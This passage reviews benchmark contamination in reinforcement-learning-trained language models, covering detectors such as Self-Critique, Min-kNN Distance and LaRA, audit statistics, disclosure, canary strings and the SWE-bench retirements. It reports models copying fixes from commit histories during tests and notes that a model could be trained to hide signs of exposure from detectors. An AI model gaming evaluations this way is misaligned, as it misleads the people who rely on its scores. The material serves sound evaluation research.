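Tao and colleagues propose a detector called Self-Critique. It relies on the idea that a model trained by reinforcement learning on a question will keep using the same reasoning even when asked for a different solution.

The model first answers the question by greedy decoding. It then receives the question again, together with its first answer and a request for a different line of reasoning, and answers greedily a second time. For each position t in both responses, a program computes the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities:

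H_t = −Σ_v p_t(v) log p_t(v)

Here p_t(v) is the probability of token v at that position. If two tokens have a 50% chance each, the entropy is 0.69. If one has 99% and another 1%, it is 0.06. This gives one sequence of entropies for each response, E₁ and E₂, and the detector's score is

score = cos(E₁, E₂) × (length of the shorter response / length of the longer one)

The program pads the shorter sequence with zeros. The cosine is the sum of the products E₁ₜE₂ₜ, divided by the product of √ΣE₁ₜ² and √ΣE₂ₜ². A high score counts as a sign of exposure.

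Suppose the first response has five tokens, with entropies (0, 0.7, 0, 0.1, 0.7). For an exposed question, the second response might have entropies (0, 0.6, 0.1, 0, 0.7). The cosine is 0.91 / (0.995 × 0.927), or about 0.99, and the length ratio is 1, so the score is 0.99. For a clean question, the second response might have eight tokens, with entropies (0.5, 0.3, 0, 0.6, 0.2, 0, 0.4, 0.1). The cosine is 0.43 and the length ratio is 5/8, so the score is 0.27.

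The formula compares the sequences position by position, so it is sensitive to small shifts. If the model repeated its first response exactly but added one predictable word at the start, the second sequence would be (0, 0, 0.7, 0, 0.1, 0.7), and the score would fall to 0.06 even though the reasoning was identical. The method may therefore depend a good deal on responses beginning the same way.

The second prompt has to include the first answer. When Tao and colleagues left it out and only asked for an unconventional approach, the detector did little better than guessing. The wording of the request mattered much less. The method also needs the probabilities of the most likely tokens at each position. The top three work nearly as well as the top fifty, but many commercial services don't provide even three.

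### RL-MIA and the main results

To test the detector, Tao and colleagues built RL-MIA, a set of training runs in which they controlled which questions leaked. They added 15 of the 30 questions from each of AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 to a collection of about 46,000 mathematics problems, including each leaked question twice. The other 15 from each year served as clean questions.

They also used two kinds of computer-generated logic puzzle that could not have been in the pre-training data. In Knights and Knaves, the solver works out who is lying. In SAT, the solver looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a set of conditions. For each kind, 50 leaked puzzles appeared three times each in a small training set, and the detector had to distinguish them from 50 clean ones.

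The results are AUCs, which here measure the chance that a randomly chosen leaked question gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one. Hanley and McNeil (1982) showed the same for medical images in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, where the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen abnormal image looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one.

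| Detector | Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Knights and Knaves | SAT | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Critique | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Self-Critique | DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Perplexity | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Perplexity | DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
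| Min-K% | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Min-K% | DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.42 |

Self-Critique's AUC is above 0.5 in all eight tests, while those of the likelihood detectors fall on both sides of 0.5. Some of the low scores are too low to come from guessing. Min-K%++, another likelihood detector, had an AUC of 0.31 on SAT with the Qwen model (95% interval 0.21 to 0.42). Reversing its verdicts would give 0.69, slightly better than Self-Critique. With the DeepSeek model, the same detector scored 0.49. Likelihoods can evidently carry some information after reinforcement learning, but an auditor wouldn't know in advance whether to reverse the verdicts.

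The choice of training algorithm made little difference to Self-Critique's performance. On Knights and Knaves with a three-billion-parameter Qwen model, its AUC was 0.61 after both PPO (an older algorithm from which GRPO derives) and GRPO, and 0.60 after DAPO, a variant of GRPO. These scores are modest, and a simpler entropy-based detector reached 0.60 after GRPO and 0.59 after DAPO.

RL-MIA also trained its models only lightly on the leaked questions. Each AIME question appeared twice, with eight responses each time, so it would have produced about 16 rewarded responses, compared with 2,560 in TTRL. A model trained in a full leaked-label run might be much easier to detect. Openly declared runs would be good tests of this, because the researchers know exactly which questions the model saw and how often.

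### Questions exposed in both pre-training and reinforcement learning

Many benchmark questions may have leaked into training twice, first through web pages and later through reinforcement learning. Tao and colleagues simulated this with GSM8K, which is widely thought to be in pre-training data. They added half of its test set to the reinforcement learning data for a small Qwen model, with each question appearing four times.

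Self-Critique's AUC was only 0.59 over the whole test set. Tao and colleagues then used perplexity to estimate how strongly each question showed signs of pre-training exposure. The AUC rose to 0.74 on the 30% of questions with the weakest signs and 0.88 on the 10% with the weakest. Random subsets of the same sizes gave 0.49 and 0.54, so the improvement did not come from using fewer questions.

They conclude that pre-training exposure hides the later leak. This is plausible, but perplexity is only a proxy for that exposure, and the selected questions may differ in other ways, such as difficulty. If the explanation is right, a detector would do worst in cases like Qwen2.5 on MATH-500, where the model could already recall many of the questions before reinforcement learning.

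### The uncertainty of an AUC from 30 questions

Each AIME result rests on 15 exposed and 15 clean questions. Hanley and McNeil give the standard error of an AUC of A, from n₁ exposed and n₀ clean items, as

SE = √{[A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀)}

Q₁ is the chance that two exposed items both rank above one clean item, and Q₂ is the chance that one exposed item ranks above two clean ones. A common approximation sets Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A).

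For A = 0.70, Q₁ is 0.538 and Q₂ is 0.576. The terms in the square brackets are 0.210, 0.678 and 1.211, which add up to 2.099. Dividing by 225 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.097. The 95% range is therefore about 0.51 to 0.89, which runs from barely better than guessing to very good. Narrowing it to ±0.05 would take about 200 exposed and 200 clean questions, many more than an AIME exam has. The logic puzzles give more precise results. For SAT with the Qwen model, Tao and colleagues report a range of 0.56 to 0.76.

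Even if a detector's AUC were known to be exactly 0.70, it would provide only weak evidence that a model had trained on a given question. Suppose the scores of exposed and clean questions follow two bell curves of equal width. At a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of clean questions, the detector catches only 18% of exposed ones. If one question in ten had leaked, only about 29% of the flagged questions would have been exposed.

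An auditor of a new model also has to choose the threshold without knowing which questions are clean. The RL-MIA figures measure how well scores rank questions within one model, and a threshold that works for one model may be wrong for another.

### Repeated tests of Self-Critique

Zhang and colleagues retrained two models on each of the RL-MIA logic sets and got AUCs of only 0.43 to 0.54 for Self-Critique. They cut responses off at 1,024 tokens, which may have lowered these scores, because two responses that both reach the limit have the same length and the length penalty then has no effect. Still, a detector that depends so much on such settings is hard to rely on.

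Their own detector, Min-kNN Distance, needs only the text of the responses. The model answers the question 32 times. A program computes the edit distance between every two responses (the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other) and divides it by the length of the longer response. It then finds each response's distance to its nearest neighbour and averages the ten smallest of these distances. A low average suggests exposure to the question, because a model trained on it keeps returning to a few ways of solving it.

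The detector's AUC averaged 0.70 over eight models. For four of them, which were publicly released, the exposed questions came from the models' own training data and the clean ones from benchmarks such as AIME and MATH-500. Ordinary perplexity scored 0.61 to 0.72 on these models, against 0.44 to 0.59 on the retrained models, whose exposed and clean questions came from the same source. The detectors therefore probably separated the released models' questions partly by source.

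### LaRA and the model's internal representations

In *LaRA*, Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026) look for traces of exposure in a model's hidden representations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes from a question before the model produces any text.

They have another model write several similar questions with different numbers, then blank out the same kind of information in all of them, such as the length of a side. Three measures follow for each layer:

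- Representation Shift Magnitude is the distance that the original question's representation moves when the information disappears, compared with the similar questions. If those move by 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 units, their mean is 10 and their standard deviation 1.58. An original that moves by 13 units scores 3 / 1.58, or 1.9.
- Directional Collapse is the cosine between the direction in which the original moves and the average direction for the similar questions.
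- The Representation Stability Index measures how much the representation varies when the blanked question is paraphrased, again compared with the similar questions. Gwak and colleagues expect less variation for exposed questions.

They standardise each measure against questions known to be clean, reverse the sign of the stability index so that a higher value of any measure indicates exposure, and average the results across all measures and layers.

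LaRA was tested on three publicly released models, using 30 questions from each model's training data and the 30 questions of AIME 2026. The AUC was 0.80 for LIMR, 0.63 for Eurus and 0.54 for Olmo. With a threshold that flagged 5% of clean questions, LaRA caught 46% of the exposed questions for LIMR, 19% for Eurus and 4% for Olmo. By the formula above, the AUC for Eurus has a 95% range of about 0.49 to 0.77, so it could be due to chance.

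The two sets of questions also differed in difficulty. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the base model behind Eurus, solved eight of the 30 exposed questions within five attempts, but only one of the AIME 2026 questions. A detector could therefore score well just by separating easy questions from hard ones. Gwak and colleagues addressed this by training Eurus and LIMR further on the RL-MIA logic puzzles, where exposed and clean questions come from the same source. LaRA's AUC was 0.62 to 0.72 for Eurus and 0.78 to 0.82 for LIMR, which is the best evidence that it detects exposure rather than difficulty.

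The paper leaves some doubt about how the measures behave. In its layer-by-layer analysis of LIMR, it reports lower Directional Collapse for exposed questions than for clean ones, but higher values count as the sign of exposure in the detection score. It also gives two AUCs, 0.58 and 0.68, for Self-Critique on Eurus after one more pass of training.

The table compares the three detectors on questions from the same source only. The ranges for Tao and colleagues cover their two main models.

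| Detector | Tested by | Access needed | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Critique | Tao and colleagues | Text and top token probabilities | 0.61–0.72 |
| Self-Critique | Zhang and colleagues | Text and top token probabilities | 0.43–0.54 |
| Self-Critique | Gwak and colleagues | Text and top token probabilities | 0.46–0.66 |
| Min-kNN Distance | Zhang and colleagues | Text only | 0.57–0.80 |
| LaRA | Gwak and colleagues | All model weights | 0.62–0.82 |

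Self-Critique got its best results in tests by its inventors, and in these studies only their own inventors have tested the other two methods. LaRA requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it to audit closed commercial models, whose developers disclose the least.

### Auditing a whole benchmark

A weak detector can be more useful on a whole benchmark, because small differences add up over many questions. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, work out how many questions such an audit needs. Let α be the share of the benchmark that leaked, and let e be the gap between the average scores of exposed and clean questions, divided by the standard deviation of the clean scores. To catch a leak 80% of the time, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, an auditor needs about

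m = (2.49 / (αe))²

questions, if the average score of clean questions is already known. If the auditor has to estimate it from an equal number of clean questions, m doubles. With bell-curve scores, an AUC of 0.70 corresponds to e = 0.74, which gives these figures:

| Share of the benchmark that leaked | Suspect questions needed, plus as many clean ones |
|---|---|
| All | About 22 |
| Half | About 90 |
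| One fifth | About 560 |
| One tenth | About 2,250 |

An audit comparing one AIME exam with 30 clean questions could reliably detect a leak only if about 87% of the exam had leaked. For MATH-500, compared with 500 clean questions, the threshold is about 21%.

These numbers are probably optimistic. When Shihab and colleagues tried the formula on models they had trained on known texts, the predicted power was 80%, but the actual power was between 1% and 74% in all nine valid tests. Simulating the actual test beforehand on items known to be exposed or clean worked better, but an outsider seldom has such items.

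Finding suitable clean questions is harder than finding enough of them. RL-MIA gets them by splitting each exam at random, but a real leak may cover the whole exam. If the clean questions come from next year's exam instead, they may differ in difficulty or style, and the detector may respond to that difference. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, saw this happen with LLM Dataset Inference, a method that compares a suspect set with a clean one. It flagged the training splits of the MMLU and DROP benchmarks for all three sizes of OLMo 2 they tested, though none had trained on them. Across 25 models, three methods gave correct verdicts in only 201 of 335 cases. None of the methods was designed specifically for reinforcement learning.

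An auditor who has the model from before reinforcement learning can run the detector on that model too. A gap between suspect and clean questions that existed before training cannot be due to the training. Shihab and colleagues used a similar control when they trained a small language model on leaked benchmark items. A weak signal that seemed to come from exposure to answers alone also appeared in a copy trained only on clean text.

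### What a positive or negative result licenses

A positive result from a well-matched audit is evidence that the model was trained on the questions or something close to them. It doesn't identify the stage of training, since Zhang and colleagues got an AUC of 0.76 on a model that had only been trained to imitate another model's solutions. It also doesn't show that the model was trained on the exact questions, since paraphrasing the questions lowered the AUC of their detector only from 0.72 to 0.71.

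The three detectors also can't show that anyone used the labels, because none of them takes the correct answer into account. TTRL also trains a model to converge on one answer per question, so a label-free run on the test questions would probably look much the same. Errors in the benchmark's labels could be better evidence. For example, training on the wind problem taught a model the dataset's slightly inaccurate label. If a model reproduced many such errors, that would be much harder to explain without access to the labels, although they might have been in its pre-training data. A positive result also doesn't show how much the leak raised the score, and in the comparisons of training and test splits the increase was often very small.

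A negative result means little unless the auditor also reports how large a leak the test could have detected. Some kinds of exposure may leave no trace that a given detector can measure, and Wang and colleagues found that later reinforcement learning can weaken the evidence of earlier contamination. Shihab and colleagues also tried a stricter method that gives a guaranteed minimum for the share of leaked questions. With 512 questions, that minimum never rose above zero, even when the leak was real. They estimate that certifying a leak of 10% to 20% would take between 3,500 and 79,000 items in each group. An audit of a 30-question exam could therefore find no evidence of contamination even if most of the questions had leaked.

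## Disclosing exposure and building clean test sets

An outside audit can miss most of a leak, so readers depend on what researchers and developers disclose about their own training. Researchers who use leaked-label RL can easily disclose the exposure because they chose it. A developer who trains on a large part of the web has to search for exposure before disclosing it, and the usual filters miss some of it.

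### Declaring a leaked-label run

A leaked-label score is a legitimate result if nobody can mistake it for an ordinary one. The run needs a name that makes the leak obvious, a place outside the ranking, and enough detail for someone else to repeat it. Chen and colleagues do most of this in their comparison of training and test splits. They label the run "RL Oracle", give it a separate column, and print the untrained model's score and the training-split scores beside it. A disclosure statement for one of their results could look like this:

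> Oracle run, trained on the test questions and their labels. For reference only, not part of the ranking.
>
> - Model: Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct
> - Training questions: the GSM8K test split (1,319 questions)
> - Reward: match with the true final answer
> - Training: GRPO, five passes, five responses per question each time
> - Checkpoint: highest validation score
> - Score on the same test split: 91.87% ± 0.31 (mean of ten evaluation runs, with 95% interval)
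> - Score before training: 88.40%
> - Score after the same training on the training split: 91.72% ± 0.31
> - Earlier exposure: unknown, but GSM8K may be in the model's pre-training data

A full disclosure would also give the number of updates and identify the validation questions. If those questions come from the test split, the test labels influenced the choice of checkpoint as well as the training. The score of a model trained on the training split matters most, because it lets readers compare the oracle with a clean run.

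Companies also train on public test questions, and a small mistake in disclosing this can change what a score means. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of grids. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 originally stated that the company had trained the model only on the public training puzzles, and reported its scores on the public test puzzles. A correction dated 24 November 2025 states that the training had covered a reshuffled mixture of both public sets, so the original chart had presented scores on exposed puzzles as clean ones. Anthropic replaced those scores with the ARC Prize Foundation's measurement of 80.0% on a semi-private set that Anthropic had not trained on. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic again disclosed that it had trained on the public puzzles and reported the Foundation's private-set score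 of 94.0%.

### Filtering by word overlap

To keep test questions out of training data, developers usually search for n-grams, which are sequences of n words or tokens, that appear in both. For example, the invented test question "A farmer has 48 sheep and sells a quarter of them. How many sheep are left?" has 16 words, so it contains 12 sequences of five consecutive words. A filter might remove any text that contains more than 40% of them.

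| Text in the training data | Shared sequences | Removed? |
|---|---|---|
| An exact copy | 12 of 12 | Yes |
| A copy with "goats" in place of "sheep" | 4 of 12 | No |
| "A farmer sold one in four of her 48 sheep. How big is the flock now?" | 0 of 12 | No |
| "Un fermier a 48 moutons et en vend le quart. Combien lui en reste-t-il ?" | 0 of 12 | No |

The answer is 36 in every case, so a model that trains on any of these texts with its answer has in effect seen the label. Replacing one noun gets a text past the filter here, because the noun appears twice and replacing it changes eight of the 12 sequences.

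Real filters use longer sequences. For longer test items, Anthropic removed documents with more than 40% overlap in 20-token sequences. For multiple-choice benchmarks, it removed documents that contained at least five exact question-answer pairs, a rule that would let through a forum thread about one question. A question as short as the one about sheep may have fewer than 20 tokens. Shorter sequences catch more copies but also more text that wasn't copied. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) compared several benchmarks with The Pile, a public collection of training text. Some of the matches with MATH were leaked questions, but others were stock phrases, such as a reminder that h stands for height.

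Anthropic found a leak of this kind when Claude Opus 4.5 gave a correct answer that didn't match its working. An AIME question asks for the probability that a random set of divisors of 2025 has 2025 as its least common multiple, with the answer given as the sum of the numerator and denominator in lowest terms. The model correctly counted 27,904 suitable sets out of 32,768, which reduces to 109/128 and gives 237. It then wrongly subtracted one set, leaving 27,903/32,768, which would give 60,671, but it still answered 237. This suggests that it remembered the answer. When Anthropic investigated, it found that the training data still contained rephrased AIME questions, official solutions, and answers written by other or earlier models.

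Filtering also has to cover every stage of training. A search of the pre-training text would not find a test question added to the reinforcement learning problems. Zhang and colleagues note that public reports often leave out the later stages, and that developers may not keep good internal records of them.

### Canary strings

A canary string is a long random code that the makers of a benchmark put in its files so that developers can find those files in training data and remove them. Searching for the code doesn't depend on the wording of the questions, so it also finds translations and paraphrases that carry the code. BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks published in 2022, introduced the practice, and many later benchmarks included its string in their own files.

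A canary string works only if the benchmark's makers include it, people who copy or discuss the questions keep it, and developers filter on it. Someone who wants to train on the test can delete it. Anthropic asks people who publish models' answers to benchmark questions to attach a canary to the answers as well, because its filters missed some of these answers.

*Reasons to care about canary strings*, a LessWrong post, reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 can both reproduce a canary string. This is expected for Gemini, since the post also reports Dave Orr's confirmation that Google does not filter on canaries. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini says that Google instead searches for the text of the benchmark questions, and considers this the stronger method because it works on pages without a canary. The post argues that it is weaker because it can leave in related material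 that a canary would have marked. Each filter catches pages that the other misses, and both writers would prefer to use the two together.

Claude Opus 4.5's ability to reproduce the canary string is harder to explain, because Anthropic says it filtered out documents containing canaries. Reproducing the string doesn't show that a model was trained on test questions, since the string could have come from an article about canaries. But a working filter would have removed that article too, so the filter must have missed some pages containing the string.

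### The case for publishing train-test overlap

Zhang and colleagues argue that any developer who reports a score on a public test should also publish either its training data or a measure of how much that data overlaps with the test. They compare this to the confidence intervals that statisticians have to report with their results. Only the developer can search the training data directly, and a developer could defeat outside detectors by training the model not to show signs of exposure.

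Zhang and colleagues examined the leading models of 30 developers, using results published before September 2024. Nine developers met their standard, four by making training data open and five by publishing an analysis. Of the other 21, Google had given too little detail about its method for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 20 had published no analysis. Zhang and colleagues contacted all 21 and obtained new information about three models. They also proposed a common protocol with shared benchmarks and scripts. Writer, Meta and Cohere showed interest, but few developers adopted it, which Zhang and colleagues attributed to a lack of incentives.

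The standard was deliberately low. Developers had to report a number for each test and describe their method, but the method did not have to be good. A developer that filtered its data in advance could count as having zero overlap, which the AIME case shows is not a safe assumption. Alibaba met the standard with Qwen2, but Wu and colleagues found that the next generation, Qwen2.5, could complete many MATH-500 questions from memory. A published analysis is therefore useful mainly because others can criticise it, and it does not prove that the data was clean.

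An overlap figure also does not show how much the overlap raised the score. To estimate this, a developer could report accuracy separately for exposed and clean questions, although the two groups may differ in difficulty.

Some recent reports disclose more than most of those in the survey, though the detail varies by model. The card for Claude Opus 4.5 describes the filters, gives their thresholds and reports that they failed on AIME. It describes contamination as low for many other tests but gives no figures. The card for Claude Opus 4.6 refers to that description and notes that contamination may have inflated the model's 99.79% score on AIME 2025.

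*Benchmark Contamination*, a summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, reports that Anthropic decided separately for each benchmark whether to publish a score. A search of the training data found most of the questions and answers from CharXiv, a test about charts in scientific papers, and a large share of the images in MMMU-Pro, a test that combines images and text. Anthropic wrote 100 altered CharXiv items meant to be about as hard as the originals. All three models tested, including one each from Google and OpenAI, scored higher on the altered items, so Anthropic kept the benchmark. This result is reassuring, but the altered items may just have been easier. Anthropic could not write equivalent items for MMMU-Pro and left out the score.

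Unlike the two Opus cards, Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has no separate heading for decontamination in its table of contents, but it lists an appendix on the websites blocked during Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Such blocking is needed when a model can search the web, because it could otherwise look up the answers. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic reviewed suspicious transcripts by hand and marked confirmed cases as wrong.

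### New tests and hidden answers

Writing a new test avoids having to search old training data. An early example is GSM1k, a set of about 1,200 school-level problems that Scale AI commissioned in 2024 to match GSM8K. Several families of models scored lower on the new problems, while the strongest models of the time did about equally well on both. People have to write and check the new problems and match their difficulty closely to that of the old ones. Otherwise, a lower score could just mean that the new test is harder.

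Competitions are a free source of new problems. Zhang and colleagues describe an informal check of GPT-4 on Codeforces programming problems, made after OpenAI had reported that the model's result there was free of contamination. GPT-4 solved all ten problems from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones. For a later example, *Opus 4.8's System Card Puts a Contradiction on the Table* (2026) points out that the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad opened on 21 March 2026, after the training cutoff of Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 96.7% against 69.3% for its predecessor. Exposure to the problems therefore doesn't explain the improvement, but the olympiad has only six problems, so the difference amounts to less than two of them.

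Dated tests also expire quickly. The September 2026 card lists a knowledge cutoff of June 2026 for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, so the olympiad from March may already be in their training data. Similarly, AIME 2025 was a clean test for Qwen2.5 but not for Claude Opus 4.5, whose web data runs to May 2025. Anthropic gives that May date for public web pages, and data it bought or generated could be newer. Replacing the questions regularly keeps a test fresh, but it costs money and makes scores from different years hard to compare.

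A program can generate as many new problems as a researcher wants, as Wu and colleagues did with RandomCalculation. But the resulting test is narrow, so a method that fails on its arithmetic might still work on competition problems. Wu and colleagues also recommend testing several families of models, which requires more training runs but makes it less likely that a result is due to one model's training history.

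Private tests keep the questions off the web, but others then cannot check them for errors and have to trust the organisation that runs the test, unless it shares the questions with an independent party. The questions may also not stay private, because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, testing a model through a company's online service sends the questions to that company, which could store them and use them for training.

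Some benchmarks publish their questions but hide the answers, and a server returns a score for each submission. This prevents ordinary leaked-label RL, but not TTRL. Without a limit on submissions, the scores can also reveal the labels, because if a researcher changes one answer and the score rises, the new answer is right. Finding an answer this way would take a great many submissions on AIME, but three are enough for any one question on GPQA-Diamond, which has four options per question. Hiding the answers also means that only the organisation that holds them can run the labelled comparison.

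OpenAI recommends password protection as a simpler measure for data that has to be online. Anthropic says its crawler doesn't access password-protected pages, so a password should at least keep a benchmark out of Anthropic's web data. But it doesn't stop someone from downloading the files and posting them elsewhere.

### OpenAI's withdrawal of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was for some time the standard test of whether a model could fix real software. Each of its 500 tasks comes from a problem reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code, and its changes must pass tests it cannot see. The human fix is public, so a model trained on the project's history may have seen the full solution.

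OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks from an older version of the benchmark. In February 2026, it stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives faulty tests and contamination as the reasons.

To look for faults, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious problems in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests required details that the report never mentioned. One, for example, fails unless the model has created a function called `get_annotation`, although a correct fix could use any name. If nobody could pass those 82 tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to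 80.9% in six months, so scores had little room left to rise.

Contamination makes such faults worse, because a model that has memorized the original fix can pass a test that an equally good programmer would fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its reasoning mentioned a parameter that the hidden tests required but the report did not, and the software version that introduced it. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points on the benchmark, slightly more than the six-month improvement. OpenAI does not say how many the model solved from memory, and the model may have inferred some of the missing details from the surrounding code.

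OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce parts of some tasks or fixes. Gemini, given only a task's identifier, reproduced the faulty line of code and its exact correction. This is good evidence of exposure, although GPT-5 could see the correct fix and might have given hints. OpenAI had another model check the strongest cases for such hints. OpenAI did not publish the share of tasks that each model remembered, or an estimate of how much this raised its score.

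The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* suggests that OpenAI may have a strategic motive, since a contaminated benchmark can make a company's rivals look better. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored slightly higher than GPT-5.2 (80.9% against 80.0%). But OpenAI's evidence also counts against its own model, and anyone can compare the published examples with the original fixes.

Anthropic continued to report SWE-bench results for Claude Mythos Preview, but used a Claude model to estimate the probability that each solution was memorized. The estimate excluded similarities that any competent programmer would produce. Mythos Preview kept a substantial lead however strictly Anthropic filtered out suspicious solutions. This result supports the ranking more than the score, and it relies on one model's estimate of what another memorized.

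OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement because its checks had found less frequent and milder contamination there, and no model had reproduced a complete fix. It retracted the recommendation less than five months later, on 8 July 2026 according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Of the 731 public tasks, a review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken ones, and a separate review by engineers found 249.

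The best model had passed 587 of those 731 tasks (80.3%). By the agents' count, only 531 tasks are sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. About 30 of the broken tasks have tests that accept incomplete fixes. Even if the model passed all of those, it must also have passed at least 26 tasks with unstated requirements, overly strict tests or misleading instructions. It could have done so through lucky guesses or knowledge of the original fix.

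A model can copy a solution during the test without having seen it in training. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. It had found that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes to the code. Filtering the training data cannot prevent this leak, so the people who run the test have to remove later commits from the files the model can read.
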